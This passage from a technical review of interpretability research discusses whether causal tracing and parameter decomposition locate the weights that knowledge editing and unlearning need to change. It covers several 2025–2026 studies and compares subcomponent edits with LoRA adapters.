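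Causal tracing also differs from editing in that it finds activations that restore an answer when the name is noisy, while editing requires finding weights that can change the answer when the name is clear. Restoring the output of layer 17 also restores whatever earlier layers contributed to it, as in the imaginary "Nobel Peace" circuit, so a large tracing effect at layer 17 doesn't mean that its weights hold the fact.

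On this view, Hase and colleagues' results show that a successful edit can't confirm causal tracing and that tracing is a poor guide to choosing a layer, but they don't refute tracing itself. Hase and colleagues still credit it with revealing the role of the subject's last token, where ROME works better on average than at other tokens. They also treated each MLP layer as a unit and used only short factual prompts, so a finer method of localisation might better predict edit success.

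### Localisation and unlearning

Location should matter more for unlearning, which aims to remove knowledge from a trained model. If an edit only suppresses an answer, someone may be able to recover it with unusual prompts or a little more training.

The evidence is mixed. *SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning, describes a controlled study in which updating randomly chosen regions worked as well as updating regions chosen by localisation. One explanation, from *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026), is that circuits change during training, especially those that rely on attention. Localisation results obtained before unlearning may therefore be out of date before unlearning ends. *Storage Is Not Strategy* (2026) treats localisation as only one input in deciding which weights to update, and also considers whether that choice should change during unlearning.

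*Where Identity Lives* (2026) found that causal tracing did help in models that process both images and text. When the models were trained to forget particular people, limiting the updates to the MLPs with the largest tracing effects made them forget more of the intended information and keep more of everything else than the same training without that limit. Updating middle-ranked MLPs removed too little, while updating random or bottom-ranked layers removed the intended information but also ruined other knowledge. Perhaps many layers can change an answer, but few can do so without side effects. Tracing was still an unreliable guide, because it also gave a strong peak for attention layers, and updating those removed hardly anything.

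It is hard to tell whether such methods find the right weights, because nobody knows where an ordinary model stores a fact. Judging one attribution method by another only shows whether they agree. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) avoided this circularity by choosing in advance where the facts would be stored. They divided 1,200 invented people into six groups and trained models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters on their personal details. They used gradient routing so that text about each group updated only that group's randomly chosen 5% of the weights available for this purpose. They marked three groups for the models to forget and three to retain.

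Boglioni and colleagues found that existing unlearning methods appeared to work when judged by the models' answers, but the methods mostly changed the wrong weights, and attacks could bring the information back. When they gave a simple gradient-based method the correct weights, it erased the information thoroughly and resisted the attacks. This is good evidence that precise localisation would help if we had it.

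The test is artificial, though. Because the researchers chose the weights one at a time, the three groups to be forgotten used about 15% of the available weights in any large part of the model. A method that selects whole layers would therefore always include many irrelevant weights. An ordinary model might store related facts in the same neurons, which would make some of these methods more precise, or it might spread each fact so widely that no small set of weights contains it.

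### Editing a parameter subcomponent

Because each VPD subcomponent reads one direction and writes another, an edit can change what it writes without changing when it acts. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* uses this to make a 67-million-parameter model complete every emoticon as a surprised face, such as ":o". The edit had to depend on context because most colons aren't part of emoticons. The paper identifies six subcomponents in the third layer's second MLP matrix that respond to the first character of an emoticon and to little else.

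They edited one of these. If $v$ is its read direction, $u$ its write direction and $u_o$ the unembedding column for "o", the new matrix is

$$W' = W - v^\top\Big(u + \alpha\,\frac{u_o}{\lVert u_o \rVert}\Big)$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the edit. This removes the old write direction and replaces it with a multiple of $-u_o$. The sign is negative because $x \cdot v$ is negative on emoticons, so the two negatives together raise the logit of "o".

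For comparison, they trained LoRA adapters, which are small low-rank updates, on the same matrix. Each training example contained the start of an emoticon and the 20 tokens on either side. Training rewarded the adapters for predicting "o" and penalised changes to the other predictions. The researchers measured side effects by KL divergence, both on tokens near emoticons and on text in general:

| Adapter | Fewer side effects near emoticons | Fewer side effects in general |
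|---|---|---|
| Trained on 10 examples | Adapter | VPD edit |
| Trained on 947 examples | Adapter | Adapter |

So the edit outperformed only the adapter with 10 examples, and only on text in general. The researchers call the example cherry-picked because they chose a task for which the model seemed to have a few dedicated subcomponents. They think better edits are possible, since they did not try to avoid disturbing the last layer.

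The result mainly supports the description of what the subcomponent reads. The subcomponent's new output would make "o" more likely after emoticons regardless of what the old output did, so the edit doesn't show how the model normally chooses an emoticon. The researchers also used the subcomponent to select the adapters' training examples and the tokens on which they measured success. An independent list of emoticons would have provided a better test.

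*Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) proposes a more general check on side effects. The check edits the weights linked to target features from a sparse autoencoder, measures on a million tokens how much of the resulting change falls on those features, and compares the score with that of a random edit.

Goodfire's follow-up post, *exploration fine tuning with parameter decomposition*, gives stronger evidence that choosing a subcomponent can limit side effects. The aim was to destroy the same model's ability to predict German while preserving its English. Training a single number, the scale of one subcomponent labelled as German, on about four tokens of German text raised the loss on German to the level of random guessing. The loss on English rose by less than 0.1 nats. LoRA adapters on all 24 matrices needed 32 tokens to do as well.

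The training protected only English by mistake, so the side effects on other languages were informative. The single-number edit left French and Spanish almost intact but damaged Italian, which the subcomponent also seems to respond to. An adapter limited to the same matrix badly damaged all three languages, so finding the right matrix wasn't enough. But the comparison of four tokens with 32 favours the subcomponent, because the decomposition and its labels had already used much more German text. The best solution also gave the subcomponent a negative scale, which reversed its effect instead of just removing it. A reversed subcomponent could disrupt German even if most of the model's knowledge of the language is in other weights.
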